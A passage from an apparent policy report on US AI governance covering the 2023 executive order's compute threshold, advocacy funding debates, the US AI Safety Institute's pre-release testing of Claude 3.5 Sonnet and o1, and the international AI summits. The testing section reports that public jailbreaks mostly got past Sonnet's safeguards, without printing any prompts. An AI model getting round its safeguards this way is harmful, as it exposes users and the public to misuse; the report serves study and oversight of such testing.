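NIST's other tasks had the same deadline, 26 July 2024. It had to write a guide to secure software development for AI and a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework that covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and help provide places for testing. The US AI Safety Institute, which the administration announced in the same week as the executive order, took up much of this work.

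Other departments had safety tasks too. The Department of Energy was to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security was to set up an advisory AI Safety and Security Board, and agencies that oversee critical infrastructure were to move toward making safety guidelines mandatory.

In a separate provision, Biden used emergency economic powers, not the Defense Production Act, to order proposed rules for American cloud companies. The rules would require the companies to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

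President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

### How the computing threshold worked

A developer can't know for certain what a model will be able to do before training it, but can estimate how much computation the training will take. The order therefore used computation to determine which models developers had to report. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

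The usual estimate for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model processes. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter.

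For a model with one trillion (10¹²) parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²⁵

That is just below the threshold. More data, or a different combination of size and data, would put the model above it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
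| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

A trillion-parameter model reaches the compute threshold after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens. Its abilities don't change abruptly at that point. The threshold is a convenient proxy for danger, and two almost identical models could fall on opposite sides of it.

Some designs also need much less computation than their size suggests. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training one that has one trillion parameters but uses 100 billion at a time on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. Better training methods can also produce the same ability with less computation. Biden told Commerce to update the conditions regularly, which was necessary to keep the threshold useful.

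The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, along with conditions on how the machines were connected. A cluster of that speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days. Training doesn't use a cluster's full speed in practice, and at 40 per cent the same job would take about 29 days. The cluster rule could therefore alert officials to facilities that could train a reportable model within weeks.

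### Civil rights and innovation in the same order

Safety came first among the order's eight principles, but most of the others belonged to the ethics and innovation frames.

| Principle | What Biden promised | Closest frame |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Testing before use, monitoring afterwards, labels for AI-generated content | Safety |
| Innovation and competition | Research, training, foreign talent, help for small developers | Innovation |
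| Workers | Job training, collective bargaining, limits on harmful surveillance | Ethics |
| Equity and civil rights | Action against discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare | Ethics |
| Consumers | Enforcement of existing protections against fraud, bias and other harms | Ethics |
| Privacy and civil liberties | Lawful and secure handling of personal data | Ethics |
| Government's own use | More AI staff, better technology, respect for rights | Ethics and innovation |
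| Global leadership | Technical progress and shared safeguards with other countries | Innovation and safety |

"Competition" in the second row mainly means competition between companies. Biden promised to address the risk that dominant firms would use their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against smaller rivals. Under the last principle, the United States should promote safety with other countries, including its competitors.

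The opening statement of purpose lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, reduced competition and risks to national security. It doesn't mention human extinction. The definition of red-teaming also mixes the frames, since testers look for flaws such as discriminatory outputs as well as unforeseen behaviour and misuse.

The order proposed different kinds of remedies for civil rights and safety. Its civil-rights principle called for compliance with existing laws, careful oversight and "rigorous regulation", while its safety provisions directed Commerce to demand specific information from a specific class of companies within 90 days. Safety advocates had a narrower set of targets and a statute that the president could use at once. Civil-rights advocates' concerns still had a large place in the order, so the safety frame joined the ethics frame in federal policy rather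 than replacing it.

### Did funded advocates create the frame?

The rival explanation gained attention two weeks before Biden signed the order, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation's main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Lazzaro's summary, three senators working on AI with Schumer each had one of these fellows: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government.

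Critics told Politico that this network was drawing Washington towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules that would restrict AI companies. The foundation also had ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, as the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation noted, and Politico found several connections to Anthropic.

The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowships. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that Horizon was a separate organisation and that his foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". He added that Horizon had begun the programme as consultants to the foundation, before it could set up its own legal entity.

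Open Philanthropy's record of a January 2022 grant makes the early relationship look closer than the first part of that reply suggests. The foundation recommended $2,869,940 for a programme, which then carried the foundation's name, that trained fellows and matched them with hosts. Ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, and five went to government, including Heinrich's office and the staff of a Senate Commerce subcommittee. The programme covered biosecurity as well as AI, so not all of them were there to work on AI.

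Horizon has also rejected the charge of advocacy, saying in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors have varied politics, and that host offices direct the fellows' work. The newspaper counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the fellows could work on policies that their funder had an interest in.

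The dispute continued after Biden left office. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that allies of "accelerationists", who want faster AI development, encouraged journalists to look into such influence. Semafor refers to fellows in Democratic Senate offices, but two of the four senators in Lazzaro's account were Republicans.

The 2022 grant preceded ChatGPT by ten months, so Open Philanthropy was not simply responding to the public alarm of 2023, and its fellows had a chance to establish themselves before the alarm began. Kingdon would expect this of policy entrepreneurs, so the advocacy explanation and the multiple streams model can both be true. The money can explain why certain people were ready with certain ideas, but it does not explain well why millions of people started using a chatbot or why senators suddenly wanted to hear about it.

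Placing a fellow in an office also doesn't show that the fellow influenced it. An office that already cares about AI is more likely to want an AI fellow, so a connection between fellows and safety proposals could run in either direction. Influence on the licensing framework, for example, is hard to judge because Blumenthal had a fellow, but Lazzaro mentions none in the office of Hawley, who supported the same framework. Drafts and emails could show who wrote what. Comparing similar offices with and without fellows would also help, especially if the comparison began before the fellows arrived.

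The most direct evidence about the order is a remark by Jason Matheny, chief executive of RAND, a large research organisation. The Washington Examiner quotes him telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" a major executive action expected from the White House the following week. Open Philanthropy had supported RAND that April and later gave it another $2.5 million for technology policy training and research. Matheny's remark is good evidence that officials received RAND's work, but he was describing his organisation's success to his own staff, and it doesn't show which provisions, if any, RAND changed.

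Khanal and colleagues argue more broadly that large technology companies influence all of Kingdon's streams, mainly to serve themselves. In a summary of their work, the National University of Singapore adds that these companies can affect how people frame problems and which solutions seem practical. The events of 2023 offer some support for this argument. Executives signed the extinction statement, testified in favour of regulation, attended Schumer's forums and agreed to commitments that they could abandon without a legal penalty.

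The order itself is harder to explain as a favor to the leading companies. It did not create the licence that Altman had requested, which might have kept out smaller competitors. The 10²⁶ threshold placed the main reporting duty on whoever trained the largest models, and Biden promised to act against dominant firms that abused their advantages. But the duty was light, and the biggest companies had already promised to do much of the testing, so they may have preferred it to stricter rules.

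Critics feared that talk of distant dangers would crowd out rules on immediate harms. Biden's order addressed discrimination, privacy and workers as well as catastrophic misuse. Congress passed neither a licensing law nor a broad law on AI discrimination in 2023, which is consistent with the critics' fear but also with an ordinary year in a divided Congress.

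## What did the US AI Safety Institute do?

Between November 2023 and January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) published draft guidance on misuse, obtained early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and worked with its British counterpart to test one model from each company. The testers could usually get past the safeguards on Anthropic's model. They had no power to delay the model's release and did not claim that their tests could show whether Anthropic should release it.

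### An office without a statute

On 1 November 2023, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish the institute within NIST to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. According to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo told academics and executives at the Bletchley Park summit that day that "the private sector must step up".

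The department wanted the institute to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test models. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy, so the institute began with some work that belonged to the ethics frame.

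Congress had passed no law creating the institute. NIST already had general powers to do research and develop standards, mainly under 15 U.S.C. 272, which the Future of Life Institute lists as the agency's basic authority. The administration could therefore set up the institute quickly, and the institute could continue if a later president revoked Biden's order. But a new administration could change its name and priorities without asking Congress, as the Trump administration did in June 2025.

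The institute's funding was small. The spending bill for fiscal year 2024 included "up to $10 million" for it. Chuck Schumer called this a down payment in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had asked for initial funding, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Yet Congress cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12 per cent the same year, as FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* reports.

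In July 2024 the institute received another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects at federal agencies. FedScoop quotes Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat, who welcomed the award but wanted "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had asked Congress for an additional $10 million but had not received it.

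The institute's supporters included industry and safety campaigners. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) reports that more than 80 organisations, companies and universities signed a letter in April asking Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full. The software industry's trade group, BSA, helped lead the effort, as did the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement a year earlier.

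### The case for measuring first

Because NIST is not a regulator, the institute couldn't fine a developer or order a company to hand over a model for testing. No other agency had broad authority of that kind either. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that, as of June 2025, Congress still had not enacted a law establishing such authority.

These limits matter less if the main obstacle to safe AI is ignorance. Officials can hardly write a sensible rule against dangerous models if nobody can measure how dangerous a model is. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, described the institute's job this way in the April 2024 announcement *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, saying its new leaders would help establish the "measurement science" behind safe and trustworthy AI.

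Raimondo published the institute's strategic vision on 21 May 2024, as the second AI summit began in Seoul. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, its two principles were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute would address immature testing methods, poor coordination between governments and a lack of standard metrics for frontier models. Its goals were to advance the science, develop and spread good practice, and support the organisations working on AI safety.

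"Safety fosters innovation," Raimondo said in the Department of Commerce's announcement of the plan. The Federation of American Scientists argued similarly that many businesses were putting off using AI because they feared the risks, and that voluntary standards would reassure them. The department had used the same reasoning in 2020, when it treated bias as an obstacle to adoption. The argument suited an agency whose purpose is to promote American industry, but it works less well when a test suggests that a company should hold a product back.

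Some members of Congress doubted that the science was ready. Soon after the institute was created, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Science Committee, led a letter to NIST. They complained that AI safety research was often self-referential, lacked rigorous criticism and had no agreed definitions, according to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*. If they were right, the country needed better measurement, but the institute had few reliable methods to start with.

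### Staff, partners and draft guidance

Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer in February 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Five more leaders joined in April, including administration officials and academics. Of the five, Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, attracted the most attention. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, FedScoop reported.

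SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called Christiano an AI "doomer" because he had once estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity. His appointment gave a specialist in loss of control over AI a senior job at a standards laboratory.

NIST began looking for outside partners the day after the institute was announced. By the first anniversary of Biden's order, the Department of Commerce counted about 280 members in the institute's consortium. Companies, universities and campaign groups could contribute expertise that a small office could not afford to hire. The institute also opened a base in the San Francisco area.

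On 26 July 2024, the deadline Biden had set for NIST's guidance, the institute released a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) for public comment. NIST says it gives guidelines for managing risks to security, the national economy, and public health or safety. Its subject was narrower than the institute's founding tasks, since it left discrimination and privacy to others. Companies did not have to follow it.

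### Early access to new models

The institute needed a developer's permission to test a model before its release. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the company on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI).

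UK AISI had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release earlier in 2024 and shared the results with the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred from Anthropic's description that UK AISI had received only shallow access. A tester who can't switch off a model's refusals may miss a dangerous ability that users eventually find with more time and better techniques.

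The institutes' reports on the late-2024 tests show how the process worked:

1. The company gave both institutes access to a version of the model for a limited period before release.
2. Staff ran practice tasks, read the results, and fixed prompts or software that were holding the model back.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They gave the company their initial findings.
5. The company released the model.
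6. The institutes published a summary and a technical report, four weeks after release for Anthropic's model and 13 days after release for OpenAI's.

The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST announced no minimum testing period or penalty for a company that withheld a model. The Congressional Research Service adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company. The institutes published results for both models, but the public had no assurance that they would publish results for later models.

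### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first joint test covered the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The second covered o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The institutes tested both models' abilities in biological research, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with similar models already available.

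In many tests, the model acted as an agent, using software tools to carry out a series of steps. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a simple loop in their technical report on Sonnet. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it in an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. The loop continued until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

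The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a competitor breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. The American institute used 40 public challenges. The British institute used 47, including 32 private ones to reduce the risk that a model had already seen the answers in its training data. British experts graded these tasks by the skill a person would need to solve them. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience, while a "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about the field.

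The testers gave each model ten attempts at a cyber task and counted one success as enough, a measure they call Pass@10. This is a reasonable measure of danger because a real attacker can keep trying, but it produces higher scores than counting every attempt separately. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put the model's score on the American cyber challenges at 45 per cent under Pass@10 and 35 per cent when every attempt is counted separately.

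The table combines these reports with two NIST summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" means the highest score among the comparison models.

| Test | Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber, technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
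| UK cyber, apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US AI development | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the AI development test, the model had to improve another machine-learning model. Zero meant no improvement, and 100 per cent meant as much improvement as people had achieved. One cell has two figures because the public summary puts o1's score on apprentice tasks at 36 per cent, while the technical report puts it at 46 per cent, level with the best rival.

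Many of the gaps are small. There were only 14 apprentice tasks in the Sonnet test, so 36 per cent means five successes, and the best rival's 29 per cent means four. The institutes expressed their uncertainty as a standard error, a measure of how much a score might change with a different sample of tasks. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is roughly:

standard error ≈ √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

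Here p is the success rate and N is the number of tasks. For Sonnet, the square root of 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 14 is about 0.13, or 13 percentage points, which is nearly twice the gap between the two models.

o1's lead on the American cyber challenges is better evidence of a real difference. It solved 18 of the 40, including every one that any comparison model had solved and three that none of them had. All three involved cryptography. The institutes found o1 otherwise largely on a par with existing models.

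Scores from the two exercises are hard to compare. Sonnet scored 57 per cent on AI development in the first exercise. It was also one of the models compared with o1 in the second, where the best of those models scored 49 per cent. If the American institute ran Sonnet again on that test, Sonnet's score must have fallen by at least eight points. Chance or a change in the test set-up could explain the fall.

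The American institute tested biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, such as interpreting DNA sequences and finding faults in experimental procedures. With bioinformatics software, Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It was about as good as the experts at reading tables, and clearly worse at interpreting figures, planning the cloning of DNA and working with laboratory procedures. The British institute did not publish its biology results for either model.

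US AISI and UK AISI point out that these questions did not test knowledge of biological weapons. A high score on them also doesn't show that a model would help someone in a laboratory. US AISI suggests an uplift study instead, in which people try to do real laboratory tasks with help from AI.

The safeguard tests gave the least reassuring result. The American institute tested a version of Sonnet's built-in safeguards against publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. In most cases, the jailbreaks worked, and the British institute also routinely got past the safeguards. NIST notes that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems, and that companies have other ways to prevent misuse. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from a group that campaigned for AI safety laws,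 still called the shortcomings alarming. Anthropic had the initial findings before it released the model.

The institutes said in both reports that nobody should treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate for release. They had little time for testing and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the models may have been more capable than they appeared. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version.

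### The turn towards national security

Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute assess o1's cyber abilities. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security supplied biology experts. The institute had already announced a more permanent arrangement, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, on 20 November 2024.

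The institute chaired the taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the other initial members came from the same four organisations, the rest of the Department of Defense, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. Members would work together on tests, risk assessments and red-teaming in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. This gave the institute access to expertise and classified information that NIST lacked, without which a small laboratory could not safely build a test of nuclear weapons knowledge.

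Biden had pushed the institute in this direction with a National Security Memorandum in October. According to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, the memorandum made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary safety testing. It also required the institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days and to report its findings to the president's national security adviser.

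NIST justified the taskforce partly in the language of the competition frame, citing the need to maintain American leadership in AI and to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. The move towards a security framing therefore began under Biden, while "safety" was still in the institute's name. The taskforce continued after the change of government, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

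### Legitimacy without power?

An AI company can benefit from government testing whatever the testers find. Anthropic mentioned the joint test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* as part of its "continued effort to partner with external experts". OpenAI also mentioned in its safety report on o1 that two governments had tested the model, but left out the results.

Critics of voluntary testing worry that such statements make an industry look supervised when it isn't. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a 2026 article in Transformer, praises the institute's technical staff but notes that neither the companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to listen to them. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) The institute's budget made the problem worse. The Center for AI Policy noted that the United States had announced less money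 for its institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had for theirs.

The agreements may also have helped the companies resist regulation. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reports that the companies signed as California legislators prepared to vote on a broad AI bill. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show why either company signed or that the agreements changed any votes.

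Defenders of the institute can reply that measurement has to come before rules. The 2024 tests partly support them. If a single extra success moves a score by seven points, a law banning models above a certain score would be arbitrary. Voluntary testing can also lead to companies fixing weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that both institutes later found weaknesses in the company's defences against jailbreaks, and that Anthropic strengthened those defences as a result. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had chosen to cooperate.

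But access need not stay voluntary until measurement improves. Congress could require every frontier developer to submit its models for testing without setting a score that they must reach. Testers would then learn about all the leading models, including those of companies that would rather not take part. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* proposes that Congress permanently authorise a testing agency with adequate money and well-paid experts. Such a statute would protect the testers' jobs and budget, but it would not give them the right to see a model unless Congress included that too.

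## What did the AI summits do for the safety frame?

Governments have held four international summits on AI since November 2023, and Switzerland is preparing a fifth. Schiff cited the early ones as a sign that the safety frame had become popular. But only the first had "safety" in its title, and the word does not appear in the declaration from the fourth. The United States joined the main agreements at the first two summits, refused to sign at the third and endorsed the declaration at the fourth.

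| Official title, place and date | Main agreement | Signatories | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Signed |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Did not sign |
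| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 87 countries and two organisations, with later additions | Endorsed |
| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June 2027 | None yet | None yet | Not yet known |

Each summit's host chooses its title, and the United States has hosted none of them. A change of title is therefore better evidence of British, Korean, French or Indian priorities than of American ones.

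### Bletchley Park: safety as the subject

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the first summit as a closed event about AI risks. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's opportunities. It also lists fairness, bias, privacy and human rights among the issues governments must address, and calls all of them "critically important".

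The signatories identified "particular safety risks" from frontier models, which could come from deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control" and could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that make disinformation worse.

The declaration contains all four parts of a frame in Entman's sense. The problem is severe harm from the most capable models. Its causes are misuse and loss of control, which are harder to prevent because nobody fully understands what the models can do. The moral judgement is that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety. The remedy is testing, evaluation and more openness from companies.

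The signatories promised little beyond talks and research. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies, while recognising that countries' approaches might differ. They also endorsed "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, so a government could sign without passing any new law.

This flexibility helps to explain why both the United States and China signed the declaration, which the UK government (2023) called a world first. But a smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies or divisions that recognised the importance of governments and developers working together. The list includes the United States but not China. Although China had agreed that frontier models might be dangerous, Western governments and their partners were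 less ready to examine the models with China.

Biden signed his executive order two days before the summit, and Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute there. Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London on the opening day, argued for a broader idea of safety that included harms people were already suffering.

### Seoul: a wider agenda and stricter promises

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. After Bletchley, Chambers reported in Technology Record that it would be a virtual meeting within six months, followed by an in-person summit in France. The hosts put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. The leaders who signed the Seoul Declaration, including Biden, treated the three as related goals.

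The summits had therefore begun to broaden beyond safety eight months before Donald Trump returned to office. His administration later criticised the focus on safety much more sharply.

At the same time, companies made their most specific safety promises of the series. Sixteen of them initially joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. The commitments work like this:

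1. A company identifies severe risks that its models might pose, and sets thresholds beyond which it would consider those risks intolerable.
2. It assesses its models against the thresholds during development and before release.
3. It explains which safeguards it will use to keep the risks below the thresholds.
4. If the safeguards cannot do so, it does not develop or deploy the model.

The companies promised to publish frameworks along these lines before the Paris summit. This went further than the White House commitments of July 2023, in which companies agreed to test their models but not to stop if the results were bad enough. The weak point is that each company sets its own thresholds, so it can keep its promise by setting them high. No government can punish a company for breaking the promise.

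### A shared report and a network of testers

The Bletchley participants also commissioned a "State of the Science" report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The British government told Parliament that the report would help build a shared understanding of what frontier AI could do and the risks it posed. Bengio's team published an interim version before the Seoul summit and full editions before the Paris and New Delhi summits, under the title International AI Safety Report.

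Bengio presented the 2026 edition in New Delhi, which kept safety on the summit's programme. Brookings notes that the report covers model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance which safeguard it will apply if a model shows a certain ability. The experts also acknowledged that benchmarks were immature and that the evidence still had large gaps. The report gives governments a common account of the risks but does not oblige them to act.

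The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the Seoul summit, where governments agreed to cooperate on the science of testing. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and China was again absent.

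Members began with a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when it should have relied on a text it was given. These tests concerned ordinary reliability rather than the catastrophic misuse that worried the Bletchley signatories. They made sense for a first attempt because the institutes needed to learn whether separate teams could measure the same thing in the same way, and they could compare results without sharing anything secret.

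By the New Delhi summit, the members had renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the group's methods but no longer mentions safety, their purpose. In March 2026 Brookings still described the American institute, by then called CAISI, as convening the network, which suggests that the work continued in both the US and Europe after the word "safety" was dropped.

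### Vance in Paris

By the time of the Paris summit, Trump had been in office for three weeks. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," said Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, after telling the audience that he had not come to discuss AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". The vice president had four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be other countries' preferred partner.
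- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free from ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of censorship.
- AI would create jobs and make workers more productive.

Vance attacked the safety frame and offered an alternative. He saw the problem as the risk that countries might waste a great opportunity. He blamed timid conferences and heavy rules, particularly European ones such as the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. He thought restrictions would unfairly favour established companies, and he proposed deregulation instead. Most of this belongs to the innovation frame, but his promise to build the most powerful systems in the United States with American chips belongs to the competition frame.

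Vance's best-known line, which the Spectator put at the top of its transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, was that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) records that he also told delegates his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters". He was arguing about priorities, and did not deny that AI could be dangerous.

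Vance took some dangers seriously. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes his warning that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military, intelligence and propaganda purposes. He also accepted that governments should protect children from predators online. In these passages he was worried about who was using the technology, whereas the Bletchley signatories had worried about models that even their makers might not control.

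Vance's objection that regulation protects incumbents deserves more attention than his insult about hand-wringing. Critics had made the same complaint in 2023 when Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency. But it is a poor argument against the Bletchley Declaration, which created no licence or other legal barrier for small companies. It also doesn't apply to every safety rule, since lawmakers can exempt small developers.

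The French president, Emmanuel Macron, disagreed with Vance about regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Safety was already a small part of the Paris agenda when Vance spoke. The summit statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. "Safe" is one word in the second priority, alongside "open", "inclusive", "transparent", "ethical", "secure" and "trustworthy". The participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and agreed that the benefits of AI depended on trust and safety. They gave more space to a new platform for public-interest AI, AI's energy use and its effects on jobs.

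The British government explained its refusal in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that her government had agreed with much of the statement, but that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The letter refers to AI security several times. Britain had hosted the AI Safety Summit, but three days after the Paris summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

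Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons for refusing the statement. It suggested that Britain and the United States had refused for opposite reasons, with Britain finding the statement too vague and Washington, judging by Vance's speech, disliking attempts to regulate AI. The speech is a reasonable guide to American thinking, but Vance did not say in it which sentence, if any, made the statement unacceptable.

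Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* mentions a more specific American concern, about the words "sustainable and inclusive AI". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, refers to wide speculation that language about diversity and inclusion was part of the reason for the US objection. If so, the administration was objecting to the ethics frame, and perhaps to environmental policy, at least as much as to AI safety.

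Some people doubted the British explanation too. The BBC reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the decision and hoped it would help British companies work closely with American ones. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US." Neither government signed, but only the British had publicly asked for more on security.

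Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which also took part at Bletchley, are missing from the Paris list too, while China signed. Absence from the list does not prove that a government refused to sign, and any that did refuse may have had reasons unrelated to safety.

RUSI describes the disappointment of safety advocates, who had expected the Paris organisers to respect the process that began at Bletchley even if priorities changed. The French hosts had already made safety a minor theme before the American vice president dismissed it as the main subject, so it would have remained minor even if the Trump administration had signed the summit declaration.

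### New Delhi: an agreement without the word

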